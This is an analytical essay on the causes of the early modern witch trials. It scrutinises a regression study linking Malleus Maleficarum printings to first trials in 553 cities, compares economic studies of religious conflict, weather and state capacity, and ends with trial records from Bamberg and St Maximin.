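About a quarter of the cities, roughly 138, ever held a witch trial. Dividing 138 by 125,163 city-years gives 0.0011, so a city that had not yet held a trial had about a one in 900 chance of holding its first in any given year. Even in the main region of the persecution, most towns of this size have no recorded trial.

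### Two measures of print

The first measure of print is the number of *Malleus* editions that printers anywhere had issued in the previous ten years:

Ideas in year t = sum of all editions from year t − 10 to year t − 1

This number is the same for every city in a given year. The second measure gives more weight to editions from nearby presses, by dividing each edition by the square root of its distance from the city:

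Nearby ideas for city i in year t = sum of (editions in city j ÷ √distance from i to j), over the same ten years

Suppose printers had issued two editions 100 kilometres from a town and one edition 400 kilometres away. The town would score 3 on the first measure and 2/10 + 1/20, or 0.25, on the second. A town 900 kilometres from all three would also score 3 on the first measure, but only 0.1 on the second. If books had most influence near the press, the second measure should predict trials better.

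The catalogue lists 28 editions of the *Malleus* from nine cities. An average of 1.09 editions appeared in the decade before each city-year, but more than half of city-years followed a decade with none, and the highest count was seven. Most books of the time had a single edition, so 28 was exceptional. More than 800 copies survive, about three times as many as of the next most popular witch-hunting manual. Still, the *Malleus* was a very small part of the book trade, making up no more than 0.4% of the titles printed in any of the nine cities between 1450 and 1650.

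Doten-Snitker and colleagues measured the influence of other trials in the same two ways, counting people tried in the previous ten years instead of editions. They measured trade connections with three standard network statistics. Degree centrality is the number of other cities a city traded with directly. Betweenness centrality shows how often a city lay on the shortest route between two others. Eigenvector centrality is high when a city's trading partners were themselves well connected. The model also includes battles between Catholics and Protestants, from Leeson and Russ's data, as well as temperature, rainfall and the type of city government.

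### What the model estimated

The model is a logistic regression, the usual method for an outcome that either happens or does not. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An event with a one-in-five chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For rare events the two are almost the same, so here a 30% rise in the odds is also a 30% rise in the probability. The equation has this form:

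log(odds of a first trial) = baseline + adjustment for the city + b₁ × editions + b₂ × nearby editions + b₃ × people tried + ...

To convert a coefficient b into a multiplier of the odds, we raise e to the power of b. The coefficient for *Malleus* editions is 0.26, and e to the power of 0.26 is 1.297, which gives the 29.7% increase. The table converts the main coefficients this way. Given the model's assumptions, the 89% interval has an 89% chance of containing the true value.

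| Factor | Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 89% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Malleus* editions, past ten years | 2.82 editions against 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
| Same, weighted by distance | One standard deviation higher | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| People tried anywhere in the sample, past ten years | One standard deviation higher | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Same, weighted by distance | One standard deviation higher | 3.42 | 2.53 to 4.66 |
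| Free or imperial city | Yes against no | 4.76 | 1.80 to 12.8 |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | Yes against no | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Seat of a bishop | Yes against no | 1.97 | 0.96 to 4.14 |

A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. For *Malleus* editions it is 1.73, so the comparison is between an average decade and one with noticeably more printing. The interval for this effect runs from 3% to 73%, which barely excludes zero. The more common 95% interval is wider and would probably include zero.

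The first prediction was that cities closer to publication "in time and space" would be more likely to hold trials. The results support this for time but not for distance. The estimate for nearby editions is slightly negative, and its interval includes zero.

Nearby trials were much better predictors. The two trial measures have to be read together because the first is negative and the second strongly positive. A city was more likely to start holding trials when there were more trials close by, but not when there were more far away.

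Trade links mattered too, though the size of the effect is unclear. Doten-Snitker and colleagues write that a one-standard-deviation rise in eigenvector centrality multiplied the odds by almost twelve. But in a note under their results, they say that they rescaled only the measures of editions, trials and battles. If the note is right, the twelvefold figure compares a city with the lowest possible score to one with the highest. A one-standard-deviation rise would then increase the odds by about 28%, and each extra direct trading partner would increase them by about 27%.

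Free and imperial cities, which governed themselves or answered only to the emperor, had almost five times the odds of a first trial that other cities had. This contradicted the study's prediction that such cities would have legal experts who would resist Kramer's loose standards of evidence. Members of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run by merchants, had much lower odds. But most Hanseatic cities were in the north and east, far from the places that printed the *Malleus* and from the main religious front lines, so the effect of membership may partly reflect location. More battles across the Empire were associated with more first trials, while battles close to a city were associated with fewer. Unusual weather made no difference.

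### How much difference 30% makes

Cities held their first witch trial at a rate of about 1.1 per 1,000 city-years. After a decade with 2.82 editions instead of 1.09, the model's estimate would be about 1.4 per 1,000. If none of the 553 cities had yet tried a witch, we would expect six of them to hold their first trial in an average decade and eight in the decade after the extra printing.

Reducing the number of recent editions of the book from the average of 1.09 to zero lowers the odds of a first trial by about 15%, which amounts to roughly 20 of the 138 first trials. If the relationship is causal, print multiplied the number of cities that began witch-hunting by about 1.2, so it was a fairly weak amplifier.

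There are two reasons to think this figure is too low. Each city that print pushed into a first trial could have influenced its neighbours, and the model counts that influence as an effect of nearby trials rather than of print. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also point out that they know where and when each edition was printed, but not how many copies were made or where booksellers sent them. Random errors in a measure like this usually shrink an estimate, so they expect that better data would show a stronger association.

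The 29.7% estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that the total number of editions rises while the distance-weighted number stays the same, which would require all the new editions to come from very far away. In practice a new edition raises both. If both measures rose by one standard deviation, the combined estimate would be an increase of only about 14%. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also ran the model with each type of measure separately and report results in line with the main version, so the assumption affects the size of the estimate more than its direction.

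### One score for every city in a year

The bigger problem is that the measure behind the 30% has the same value for every city in any given year. The data set has 125,163 city-years, but for this question it has only about 250 different years. The editions also fall into two groups, one before 1521 and the other after 1573, so the model in effect compares the years during and just after those two periods with the rest.

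Anything else that changed across the Empire at the same times could therefore produce the same result. After 1573, hostility between Catholics and Protestants grew, harvests were poor, prices were high, and princely courts had more university-trained lawyers. The model accounts for battles, weather and the total number of recent trials, but not for the other changes. It has no term for the calendar year or for a trend over time.

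Researchers often deal with this by giving each year its own baseline, so that they compare only cities within the same year. That would remove the effect here, because the edition count is the same for every city in a given year. Only the distance-weighted measure could still show an effect, and it showed no relationship with first trials.

The shared score also makes the interval look more precise than it is. The model treats 553 cities in 1585 as 553 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of recent editions. If something affected the whole Empire that year, the cities together provide something closer to one. Allowing for this would widen the interval, which already comes close to zero.

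A useful check would be to replace the *Malleus* with another popular Latin book printed at similar times, perhaps a legal textbook. If that book also predicted witch trials, that would show that the edition count reflected the period rather than the book's influence. Doten-Snitker and colleagues added nine other witch-hunting manuals, which raised the average number of recent editions from 1.09 to 3.48. The results stayed the same and became no more precise. They conclude that the *Malleus* alone captures the influence of printed manuals, but we would see the same thing if both counts only tracked the decades when trials were common.

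They also tried windows of five and twenty years instead of ten. With these, they found no immediate relationship between the *Malleus* and trials, and they interpret this as a sign that people needed time to read the book and pass on its ideas. That is reasonable for a long Latin treatise. However, a longer window also makes it harder to separate any effect of the book from everything else that happened in the period.

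Any city that held its first trial in the 1560s has a score of zero, because no one had printed the book for forty years. Those cities count against the hypothesis, even though judges there could still have used older copies.

### Why distance may not have mattered

Doten-Snitker and colleagues argue that the lack of a distance effect fits their theory, because a book can travel far without its contents changing, whereas a rumour about a trial weakens as it passes from town to town. The argument has some merit, since a customer in Trier could buy an edition printed in Venice.

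But they make this argument after the result. They had predicted that exposure would be greatest near the printing cities, and a finding in that direction would have counted as support for the theory. If no effect of distance also counts as support, then distance cannot test the theory. They call their design "a hard test" because a crude measure still picked up a relationship, but it did so only in the version without distance.

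The distance result is also less reliable than it looks. The average distance-weighted score is 0.06 and the highest is 9.70, about 80 standard deviations above the average. A score that high requires a distance close to zero, so it almost certainly belongs to a city that printed the book. Four of the nine printing cities had no trials, and three of the other five had none after 1489. A few extreme city-years with no first trial could therefore pull the estimate down. Leaving out the printing cities, or capping the highest scores, would show whether towns near a press behaved differently from those far away.

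### Did printers follow demand?

Publishers may have reissued the *Malleus* because people were already interested in witches. Doten-Snitker and colleagues answer this objection with evidence from the nine cities where the book was printed. If local demand had led to new editions, they argue, those cities should have held more trials, and printers in more cities should have issued the book.

This rules out demand from readers in the printers' own towns, but not demand from elsewhere, which is more likely for a Latin book. A Frankfurt publisher in 1580 sold to lawyers and clergymen across the Empire, many of whom had heard about the hunts of the previous two decades.

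Using only editions from earlier years doesn't solve the problem either. It ensures that a book came before a city's first trial, but not that it came before the wider revival of trials. Suppose that trials in the 1560s and 1570s encouraged publishers to reprint the *Malleus*, and that trials kept spreading for unrelated reasons. Cities that held their first trials in the 1580s would then appear to follow the new editions, even if nobody there had read the book.

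Doten-Snitker and colleagues support their interpretation with individual cases. Nuremberg's city council consulted the *Malleus* in 1489 when considering charges against local people, and authorities in Trier explicitly used the book in the early 1580s to justify and conduct trials. Trier is the better example, because Nuremberg executed no witches until 1659. Their claim that the book also influenced the *Carolina* conflicts with Jerouschek and Behringer's finding that the drafters of that code passed it over.

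The paper's most detailed case begins with Kramer's investigation at Ravensburg in 1484. Afterwards, the local chaplain who had invited him received a recommendation from Rome as a notary for inquisitions. He used it to get a better post at nearby Isny, where he promoted a hunt in the bishopric of Konstanz that led to the execution of dozens of people. This matches the theory's account of ideational diffusion, because the chaplain learned a new view of witches and then acted on it somewhere else. But no printed book was involved. He learned the idea from Kramer in person, before the *Malleus* was in print, and the idea spread when he changed jobs.

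### Imitation between cities

Nearby trials had the largest and most precisely estimated effect on the spread of persecution. A rise of one standard deviation in nearby trials more than tripled the odds of a first trial, whereas the same rise in *Malleus* editions increased them by less than a third. Because the measure of nearby trials depends on distance, it compares cities within the same year, unlike the edition count.

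Doten-Snitker and colleagues interpret this as learning. Town leaders traded with their neighbours, heard about trials and saw that other respectable governments were holding them. Later, rulers could also hire *Hexenkommissare* (witch commissioners), specialists in running hunts who moved between territories.

Neighbouring cities could also start trials around the same time without influencing each other, because they often had the same prince, laws, bad harvests and passing armies. The model controls for weather and battles but not for who ruled a city, apart from a few broad categories. Trials could also spread directly from town to town without much exchange of ideas. A suspect under torture could name people she claimed to have seen at a sabbath, and some of them might live in the next town. That town could then hold its first trial because of her accusations, even if its judge had never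 studied the elaborated theory.

All three explanations predict clusters of trials, so the model can't be used to distinguish between them. Court records could help where they show why officials opened a case. None of the three required a press nearby, and the letters that spread the well-poisoning accusation in 1348 had worked in much the same way.

### First trials and deaths

A first trial marks when a city took up witch-hunting, which is what a theory of diffusion is about, but it indicates very little about how many people died. One city in the sample tried 219 people in the year of its first recorded trial, and this counts as one event, just as it would if the city had tried one woman and released her.

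The model drops each city after its first trial. A city that tried a single suspect in 1480 leaves the data seven years before the *Malleus* went on sale, so nothing that happened there afterwards can affect the results. If a city held a small first trial in 1590 and killed hundreds in 1630, the later killings aren't counted either. Going by the rounded averages that Doten-Snitker and colleagues report, the first-trial years in the model involved between 600 and 1,900 defendants in total, while Leeson and Russ have records of more than 43,000 across Europe.

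Whether print was an amplifier or a driver depends on how many more people died because of it. If the *Malleus* made judges torture more suspects for the names of accomplices, its main effect would have been on the size of hunts, which a model of first trials would not measure. If it made towns hold a few more small trials, the model would exaggerate its importance. A natural next step would be to count the people tried in every year, including years after the first trial.

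The sample also leaves out villages and small towns, where most people lived and where many trials began with a quarrel or a hailstorm. Doten-Snitker and colleagues chose cities because the records are better, and they acknowledge that the sample misses rural persecution. So their finding on weather applies to places where many people did not farm for a living. Their finding on print probably also applies best to cities, since literate officials and booksellers were there.

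A "first trial" is the first one in the surviving records. Leeson and Russ's collection covers the Rhineland better than other regions, and the model adjusts for this. Cities outside the well-covered area had about 62% lower odds of a first trial, which could reflect fewer trials or fewer records. If older court papers were more likely to be lost, some cities' first trials will seem later than they were, in decades when more manuals were available.

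### What newspapers made of the result

The paper's conclusion describes the association between manuals and new trials as "modest", which most of the coverage left out. Sankaran (2024), in *How one of humanity's most important inventions fuelled deadly witch hunts*, an article for the Independent, wrote that manuals "played a key role" in the persecution of nearly 90,000 women. That figure is an estimate of everyone prosecuted in Europe, including men, and the study does not estimate how many of them were prosecuted because of a book.

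Cosmos wrongly reported that each new edition was linked to more trials in the city where it was printed. The study found no relationship with distance from the press, and most of the printing cities had no trials after 1489. A year later, an essay in The India Forum (2025) overstated the rise when it cited the same research for "a sharp rise in witch trials whenever new editions" of the *Malleus* or similar texts appeared. The rise was from 1.1 to 1.4 first trials per 1,000 city-years, averaged over a ten-year window.

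The paper's own wording gave the journalists some encouragement. Doten-Snitker and colleagues open their conclusion by saying that the spread of ideas "drove" the great witch hunt, and add that cities closer in time and space to publication were more likely to start trials. Natale, writing for Biography.com, quoted the sentence about closeness but left out one shortly after it that reports no relationship with distance.

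As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a re-analysis, although the data and code are publicly available in the Harvard Dataverse. The most valuable addition would be a measure of print that differs between cities in the same year and isn't caused by local interest in witches. *How the medium shapes the message* (2015), a study of printing and famous people, shows one way to look for it. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so cities farther away tended to get their first press later. The researchers used distance from Mainz to estimate how the arrival of a press affected the emergence of scientists, artists and political leaders.

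That method would not work for witch trials without changes. It works only if distance from Mainz affects the outcome solely by delaying the press, but Mainz is in the Rhineland, close to the centre of the persecution. Cities near Mainz were also near weak territorial courts and religious borders. A better test would compare towns where an accident interrupted the supply of books, such as the sudden death of the only printer, with towns that had no such interruption, provided that there were enough of these accidents and that the towns' trial records survive.

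## Statistical tests of religious conflict, weather and weak courts

Economists have used similar regressions to test whether religious conflict, cold weather or weak courts contributed to the witch trials. If these factors produced most of the trials, print can only have amplified the persecution. Each explanation has some support, but the studies cover different places and count trials differently, so we can't simply rank their estimates against each other or against the 30% that the study of 553 cities found for print.

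### Trying witches to win believers

Leeson and Russ argue that the Catholic and Protestant churches competed for believers partly by trying witches. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had few rivals in western Europe and used force against them. After Martin Luther's protest of 1517, it could no longer do this in much of Germany, because many princes had become Lutherans. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg, a treaty between the emperor and the Lutheran princes, made Lutheranism legal and let each prince choose his territory's religion. The churches now had to attract believers because they could no longer coerce them.

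Villagers already feared witches and wanted trials. By prosecuting witches, officials of either church could advertise that their side offered better protection from the Devil. Leeson and Russ compare this to American parties campaigning hardest in the states that either could win. If they are right, trials should increase after 1517, surge after 1555 and decline after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Empire. Trials should also be rare in Spain and Italy, where the Church could still use inquisitions against Protestants.

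The broad pattern fits the theory, which also explains why most defendants belonged, at least officially, to the same church as their prosecutors. A court that wanted to display its zeal could prosecute someone of any religion, whereas a court using witchcraft charges to kill religious opponents would be expected to target members of other churches. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count for more prosecutions because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed". This could be competition between churches, although the petitioners may just have been copying their neighbours.

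Leeson and Russ say little about print, but it is compatible with their theory that witch trials served as advertising. Hundreds or even thousands of people came to some executions, and a woodcut publicised the burning of four people at Wittenberg in 1540. News-sheets could have spread a ruler's reputation for witch-hunting to people who had never seen a burning, but nobody has tested whether they did.

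### Counting battles and defendants

To test the theory, Leeson and Russ used their records of 43,240 defendants in 21 countries, at least 16,333 of whom died. No systematic figures exist for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each territory, so Leeson and Russ used warfare as a measure of competition. They counted 424 battles in nine religious wars between 1522 and 1654.

Each observation in their main analysis is one country in one decade between 1500 and 1699. That would make 420 observations, but they have only 233, because they treat a decade without surviving trial records as missing rather than as a decade without trials. The equation has this form:

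ln(people tried) = baseline + b × battles

"ln" is the natural logarithm, so b is roughly the proportional change in the number of people tried for each extra battle. Without adjustments, b is 0.078, or about 8% more people tried per extra battle. Giving each decade its own baseline, which removes changes that affected all of Europe at once, barely alters this. Giving each country its own baseline as well reduces b to 0.031, or about 3%.

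The 3% estimate comes from comparing each country with itself over time. For example, it measures whether Germany tried more people in decades when it had more battles than usual, after allowing for Europe-wide changes. Leeson and Russ prefer the 8% estimate because lasting differences in loyalty to the Catholic Church are part of their theory, and they call the 3% figure conservative. But countries also had lasting differences in their courts, their beliefs about witches and the survival of their archives, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the effect of conflict itself.

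Suppose a country would have tried 100 people in some decade. If it had ten more battles and b is 0.031, it would try about 136, because the number rises by a factor of e^(10 × 0.031), or 1.36. If b is 0.078, it would try about 218. Ten extra battles is a large increase, since the average country had 1.6 per decade, although one had 62.

Battles alone account for only about 6% of the variation between these observations. Switzerland tried 9,796 people, almost a quarter of the total, but had only four of the battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Hungary, Norway and Finland tried more than 3,200 people between them, and the data include no battles in any of the three. *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)* (Moss and Kroeker, 2025) maps the same data and highlights the places where hunts and religious conflict overlap. The two do overlap in parts of Germany,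 but the map isn't independent evidence for the theory.

Modern borders could distort the results because they cut across early modern states, so Leeson and Russ divided Europe into squares 250 kilometres wide and repeated the analysis. Each extra battle was associated with about 6% more people tried, even after they gave every square and decade its own baseline. They also calculated that unmeasured causes would have to be at least 2.6 times as influential as the measured ones to explain the result away. That calculation included weather, income and taxes but left out the country baselines, which had cut the estimate by more than half.

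### Future battles and the lull before the Thirty Years' War

Some countries might have been prone to both war and witch-hunting for a reason unrelated to competition between churches. Leeson and Russ checked for this by adding the number of battles in each of the following two decades to their statistical model. A battle in the 1620s can't have caused a trial in the 1610s, so if future battles predicted trials, some other cause would probably lie behind both. The estimate for current battles stayed at 3%, while the estimates for future battles were less than half as large and not statistically different from zero.

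The dates of the largest hunts are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the data, trials across Europe peaked around 1590 and 1610, but religious warfare declined between about 1585 and 1615. Leeson and Russ reply that this period was a religious "cold war", in which Catholics and Protestants in the Empire expected to fight and formed military alliances, the Protestant Union in 1608 and the Catholic League in 1609. Churches could certainly compete hard for believers without fighting.

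But this reply undermines the check with future battles. If the tension that led to the Thirty Years' War also produced the trials around 1610, then battles in the 1620s and 1630s should predict those trials. Leeson and Russ found that future battles did not predict trials, and treated this as support for their theory. They could answer that a single exceptional build-up might not show up in an average over two centuries, but then the regression provides very little evidence about the period when courts tried the most people. The second great German wave, around 1630, fits their theory better because it came during the war.

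Another problem is that, in the study of 553 cities, battles across the Empire were associated with more first trials, but battles close to a city were associated with fewer. The researchers call the Empire-wide count direct exposure to conflict, though the term fits nearby battles better. *Witch Trials: Discontent in Early Modern Europe* (Hudson 2016), a working paper that follows about 355 regions year by year, also found that fighting within a region strongly reduced trials.

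These results can all be true. A court can't easily hold trials while an army is plundering the district, but a ruler 150 kilometres away may become more anxious about religion. Leeson and Russ's squares are almost as large as modern Bavaria, so their analysis can't separate the two situations. Still, the advertising theory implies that trials should be most common where the struggle for believers was fiercest, and nearby fighting is a poor measure of how fierce it was. Another explanation, suggested in the city study, is that new religious ideas about a struggle between good and evil may have encouraged both the wars and the witch trials.

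### Cold weather

In *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe*, Oster (2004) tested the idea that people blamed witches for crop failures during the Little Ice Age, when temperatures were about one degree Celsius lower than in earlier centuries. Oster compared the number of trials with temperature by decade in 11 regions between 1520 and 1770, including Scotland, Finland, Geneva and the area under the Parlement of Paris. When a region's temperature was one standard deviation lower, its number of trials was about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

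This result held when she gave each decade its own baseline and when she left out any one region. In her yearly figures for Geneva, a fall of one standard deviation in the average temperature of the previous three years went with a rise of about 0.39 standard deviations in trials, though that estimate was only marginally significant.

Oster's study has two main weaknesses. Its weather data came from only five areas, so several regions shared the same temperatures and the evidence is thinner than 170 observations would suggest. None of its trial records came from Germany, which accounts for 38% of the defendants in Leeson and Russ's data.

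Leeson and Russ repeated the test with Oster's weather data and their own larger set of trials, first for the seven countries containing her regions and then with Germany added. Decades that were one standard deviation colder had 8% to 16% more trials, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in battles went with 27% to 46% more people tried. This comparison favours battles because the model had no country baselines. Using the 3% estimate from the stricter model, the same increase in battles would add only about 17%.

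Leeson and Russ acknowledge that their result does not disprove the weather theory, since old temperature figures are unreliable and the decade baselines absorb much of the variation. An article for VoxEU, an economics website, omits this caveat and describes bad weather as having "no relationship with witch trial activity".

The effect of weather does not always disappear with more data. Hudson assembled 30,036 trials between 1500 and 1760, along with temperature and rainfall for each season. Cold springs and summers, the main growing season, were followed by more trials for up to four years, while cold autumns and winters were associated with fewer. A one-degree shock was associated with almost four times as many trials in a year. The results were strongest in north-western Europe, including Germany.

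I expect yearly data to work better here, because villagers reacted to particular disasters. On 27 May 1626 a frost destroyed the vines and damaged the grain around Bamberg and Würzburg. A chronicler wrote that the common people asked why their prince had waited so long to punish the witches who were spoiling the crops. An average temperature for Germany in the 1620s would barely reflect a frost like this.

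Hudson's economic results are less consistent. Trials were rarer where income per person was higher, and in England they roughly doubled in years when the economy reached a low point. But Hudson found no comparable effect of wages and generally none of grain prices. Bad summers may therefore have led to trials through hunger, or more directly through the belief that witches made storms. The same paper cites a study of Jewish communities in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800, in which colder growing seasons raised the chance of an expulsion or massacre within five years from 2% to between 2.5% and 3%. Cold weather therefore seems to have encouraged the persecution of Jews as well as of accused witches.

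### Warm weather and witch trials in Scotland

Scotland shows the opposite pattern, with counties holding more trials after warmer periods. Christian (2017), in *Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland*, compared counties year by year using records of 3,098 suspects between 1563 and 1727. When the average temperature over five years was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a county held a trial in a given year rose by about four percentage points. Future temperatures did not predict trials.

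Christian argues that good harvests gave local elites in Scotland the money to act on existing accusations, rather than making people more afraid of witches. Landowners and town councils paid most of the cost of a trial, and the accused seldom owned enough for anyone to recover it. In Aberdeen in 1596, imprisoning one suspect cost £20, which was 120 days' wages for a labourer earning 40 pence a day (at 240 pence to the Scottish pound).

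To test this, Christian looked at the prices of wool and herring, exports that provided much of the elite's income. Trials increased when either price rose, by 0.15 standard deviations for wool and 0.10 for herring. The price of oats, the staple food, had no statistically significant effect in most versions. This isn't strong evidence that oat prices had no effect, since one estimate was a fall in trials of 0.13 standard deviations, almost as large as the rise for wool. The temperature result also relies on temperature differences between Scottish counties in the same year, which must have been slight in such a small country.

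If Christian is right, the finding doesn't refute Oster's. Bad harvests could have increased the demand for trials while good ones made them easier to pay for, and which effect was larger would depend on who paid. Christian also accepts that religious competition may have mattered. A later version of the study, *The Political and Economic Role of Elites in Persecution*, appeared in 2019.

Politics could also outweigh both effects. Scottish authorities prosecuted two people in 1660, the year the English occupation ended, and 612 over the next two years. In *Church Politics, Sectarianism, and Judicial Terror*, Kulkarni and Pfaff (2022) connected Scottish accusations to the long dispute between the Crown and the Protestant church, and concluded that an established church can turn its powers of discipline against the state. That dispute was also a religious conflict, but a count of battles would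 miss much of it.

### Taxes and the rule of law in France

Many historians think that strong central governments restrained witch-hunting. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, tested this with tax records. Witchcraft was hard to prove under ordinary rules of evidence, so a region with many witch trials probably had local judges who ignored those rules. Johnson and Koyama reason that a government needs courts that apply the law uniformly in order to collect taxes, and that witch trials would have declined as a side effect of building up those courts.

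They also argue that trials spread fear. A local judge who holds a trial satisfies his neighbours but makes people in the next district more afraid of witches, so the judge there faces more demands for trials. The first judge has no reason to care about this, but a central court responsible for both districts has a reason to be stricter. Printed reports could spread that fear further.

Johnson and Koyama divided France into 21 regions and the years from 1550 to 1699 into three periods. They measured the strength of the state by how much of the *taille*, the main direct tax, it collected per person. In the first period 12 regions held witch trials, in the second seven, and in the third only three. Where tax per person rose by about one standard deviation, trials fell to 0.44 of their previous number. Starting from the average of 36 trials, that leaves about 16. (The paper describes this as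 16 fewer trials, but its own ratio implies 20 fewer.)

The analysis compares each region with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as being on a border. The result also held when Paris or Alsace was left out, although it became less certain without Alsace. But only 14 regions contribute to the main estimate, with three observations each, and five or six regions account for most of the trials.

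The dates also suggest that rising taxes were more a sign of a stronger state than a cause of judges' restraint. Revenue per person from the *taille* rose about fourfold between 1635 and 1660, but the Parlement of Paris, the highest appeal court, was already rejecting most death sentences for witchcraft before 1600. In a 2012 draft, Johnson and Koyama wrote that higher tax capacity "caused" judges to follow the law more closely. In the published version, they wrote "associated with", which is as much as the evidence supports.

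They couldn't run the test for the Empire because most of its states left no usable tax figures. They count this absence as support for their theory, since a fragmented empire would not collect taxes uniformly. The missing figures are reasonable evidence of fragmentation, but the theory remains untested in the Empire and Switzerland, where about three-quarters of the executions took place. Leeson and Russ tried a wider test with tax revenue from six countries, but Germany and Switzerland were again missing. Higher revenue was associated with fewer people tried in total, but not with fewer per head of population.

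Scotland complicates the idea that central power protected suspects. Local elites there needed permission from the Privy Council or parliament in Edinburgh to try a witch. Christian found that good weather increased trials more in counties with more justices of the peace. Johnson and Koyama point out that Edinburgh had strict rules on torture but failed to enforce them, and that Scotland executed about three times as many witches as England. So Edinburgh controlled who could hold a trial, but not how they conducted it. A central government seems to have saved lives when it reviewed verdicts and could overrule local judges.

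### Why the estimates can't be combined

These findings mostly concern different stages of a persecution. Frost and hunger made villagers more likely to accuse someone. Religious rivalry gave rulers a reason to listen, local wealth paid for the trial, and a strict higher court could stop it. This could all happen without a printing press, although print could have added to the villagers' fear and the rulers' interest.

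None of the studies that count all the defendants includes any measure of print. The table shows what each one covers.

| Study | Compares | Counts | Print | Religious or political conflict | Courts or government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeson and Russ | Countries by decade | People tried | None | Battles | Tax revenue, for six countries |
| Oster | 11 regions by decade | Trials | None | None | None |
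| Hudson | About 355 regions by year | Trials | None | Fighting in the region | None |
| Johnson and Koyama | 21 French regions in three periods | Trials | None | None | Tax revenue |
| Christian | Scottish counties by year | People tried | None | Years of political crisis | Justices of the peace |
| Study of 553 cities | Cities by year | First trial only | Editions of the *Malleus* | Battles | Type of city government |

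The city study comes closest to testing print, conflict and government together, but it leaves out everyone a city tried in later years. The other studies can't make up for this. When Leeson and Russ put battles, weather, income and taxes into one model, only England and France had all the data, which left 33 observations. They sensibly did not use the model to judge which cause was larger.

Their decade baselines also remove any effect that print had across Europe. If new books made judges everywhere more willing to try witches in the 1580s, the increase would be included in the baseline for that decade. The 3% estimate for battles is therefore compatible with a large effect of print or with none.

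A better study would cover the territories of the Empire, with the number of people executed in each one every year and data on religion, harvests, rights of appeal and the local book trade. As of late 2026 nobody seems to have published one. It would be difficult because records have been lost and the causes often occurred together. For example, Hohenberg executed witches at about seventy times the rate of neighbouring Württemberg. The two had much the same weather, and booksellers could supply both, so neither harvests nor access to print is likely to explain a gap that large. But Hohenberg was Catholic and Württemberg was Lutheran, and their courts also differed. A regression on these two territories could not separate the effects of religion and courts, so the study would need many more pairs, including neighbours with the same religion but different courts.

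## What trial records show about how hunts grew and stopped

Regressions measure only the outcomes of court action. Interrogations, appeals and officials' letters from individual hunts often record who accused whom, and occasionally why a judge stopped believing the accusations.

### One arrest after another in Bamberg

Most large hunts began with an accusation of *maleficium* and grew through the names that suspects gave under torture. Officials arrested some of the people named, tortured them in turn and asked whom they had seen at the sabbath.

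A prisoner's letter from Bamberg, in Franconia, describes how people were forced to accuse others. Between 1626 and 1631, the officials of Prince-Bishop Johann Georg Fuchs von Dornheim put several hundred people to death there, about 600 by the usual estimate. One of them was Johannes Junius, a burgomaster, who wrote secretly to his daughter Veronica in July 1628, when torture had so injured his hands that he could hardly hold a pen. Six prisoners had accused him. He wrote that they had all lied under compulsion and begged his forgiveness before they died.

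Junius denied everything under torture with thumbscrews, leg-screws and ropes that hauled him up by the arms. The executioner then pleaded with him to make something up, because the torture would continue until he did. Junius invented a woman who turned into a goat and made him renounce God. His questioners then asked for accomplices. When he said he had recognised nobody at the sabbath, they asked whether the bishop's chancellor had been there, and he agreed. They told him to go through the town street by street and name people. He gave eight names for one long street but left out a man on the market place whom they had in mind. They handed him back to the executioner, he named that man too, and he died in August.

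According to the court's minutes, Junius confessed without torture, after "urgent persuasions". Someone who had only the minutes would not know that he invented his confession and was prompted. For most German suspects, such minutes are the only surviving record, if any record survives.

Junius's judges sat on a commission of jurists that the bishop had put in charge of witch cases in place of the ordinary town court. The commission answered to him, and in 1627 he built a special prison for the suspects. Chancellor Georg Haan, who had a reputation for leniency, asked the Imperial Chamber Court for help when the commission arrested his family. Despite the court's order, Haan, his wife, his daughter and his son all died in the hunt, which shows that the commission could remove the people best placed to stop it.

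Books are harder to find in these records, and Junius mentions none. The auxiliary bishop, Friedrich Förner, preached against witches and published a volume of his sermons in the mid-1620s, as the worst of the hunt was beginning. Junius must already have known roughly what witches were supposed to do, because he invented a confession that satisfied his judges. He might have learned it from hearing Förner preach, at an execution or from print, but the file doesn't show which.

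The hunt ended in 1631. Refugees from Bamberg had complained to the emperor, Ferdinand II, who ordered the bishop to follow proper procedure and to stop confiscating the property of the condemned. A Swedish army was also approaching, and the bishop soon fled, so it is impossible to tell how much the emperor's orders would have achieved on their own.

### How fast a chain of denunciations grows

A register from the lands of St Maximin, an abbey outside Trier, indicates how many names torture could produce. In the late 1580s and early 1590s, the abbey's courts executed about 300 people, who had made roughly 6,000 accusations, or 20 each. Many named the same neighbours, so the accusations fell on about 1,400 people. Even in this hunt, one of the worst in Europe, there was only about one execution for every five people named. Officials chose whom to pursue, usually those named by several prisoners.

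The number that matters for the size of a hunt is how many new suspects each suspect leads the court to arrest. Call it r. If a hunt starts with one person and r stays the same, the total after n further rounds of arrests is:

1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ = (rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (r − 1)

The figures below are an illustration with invented values of r, not measurements from any hunt.

| New arrests per suspect (r) | Total after 10 further rounds | Total after 30 further rounds |
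| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 182 |
| 1.5 | 171 | More than 500,000 |

At 1.5, ten further rounds turn one arrest into about 170, and a third of those arrests come in the last round. At 0.5, the chain ends after about two arrests in total. The last figure in the table is impossible because a real chain slows when it runs out of people, money or prison cells, or when it reaches someone powerful enough to stop it.

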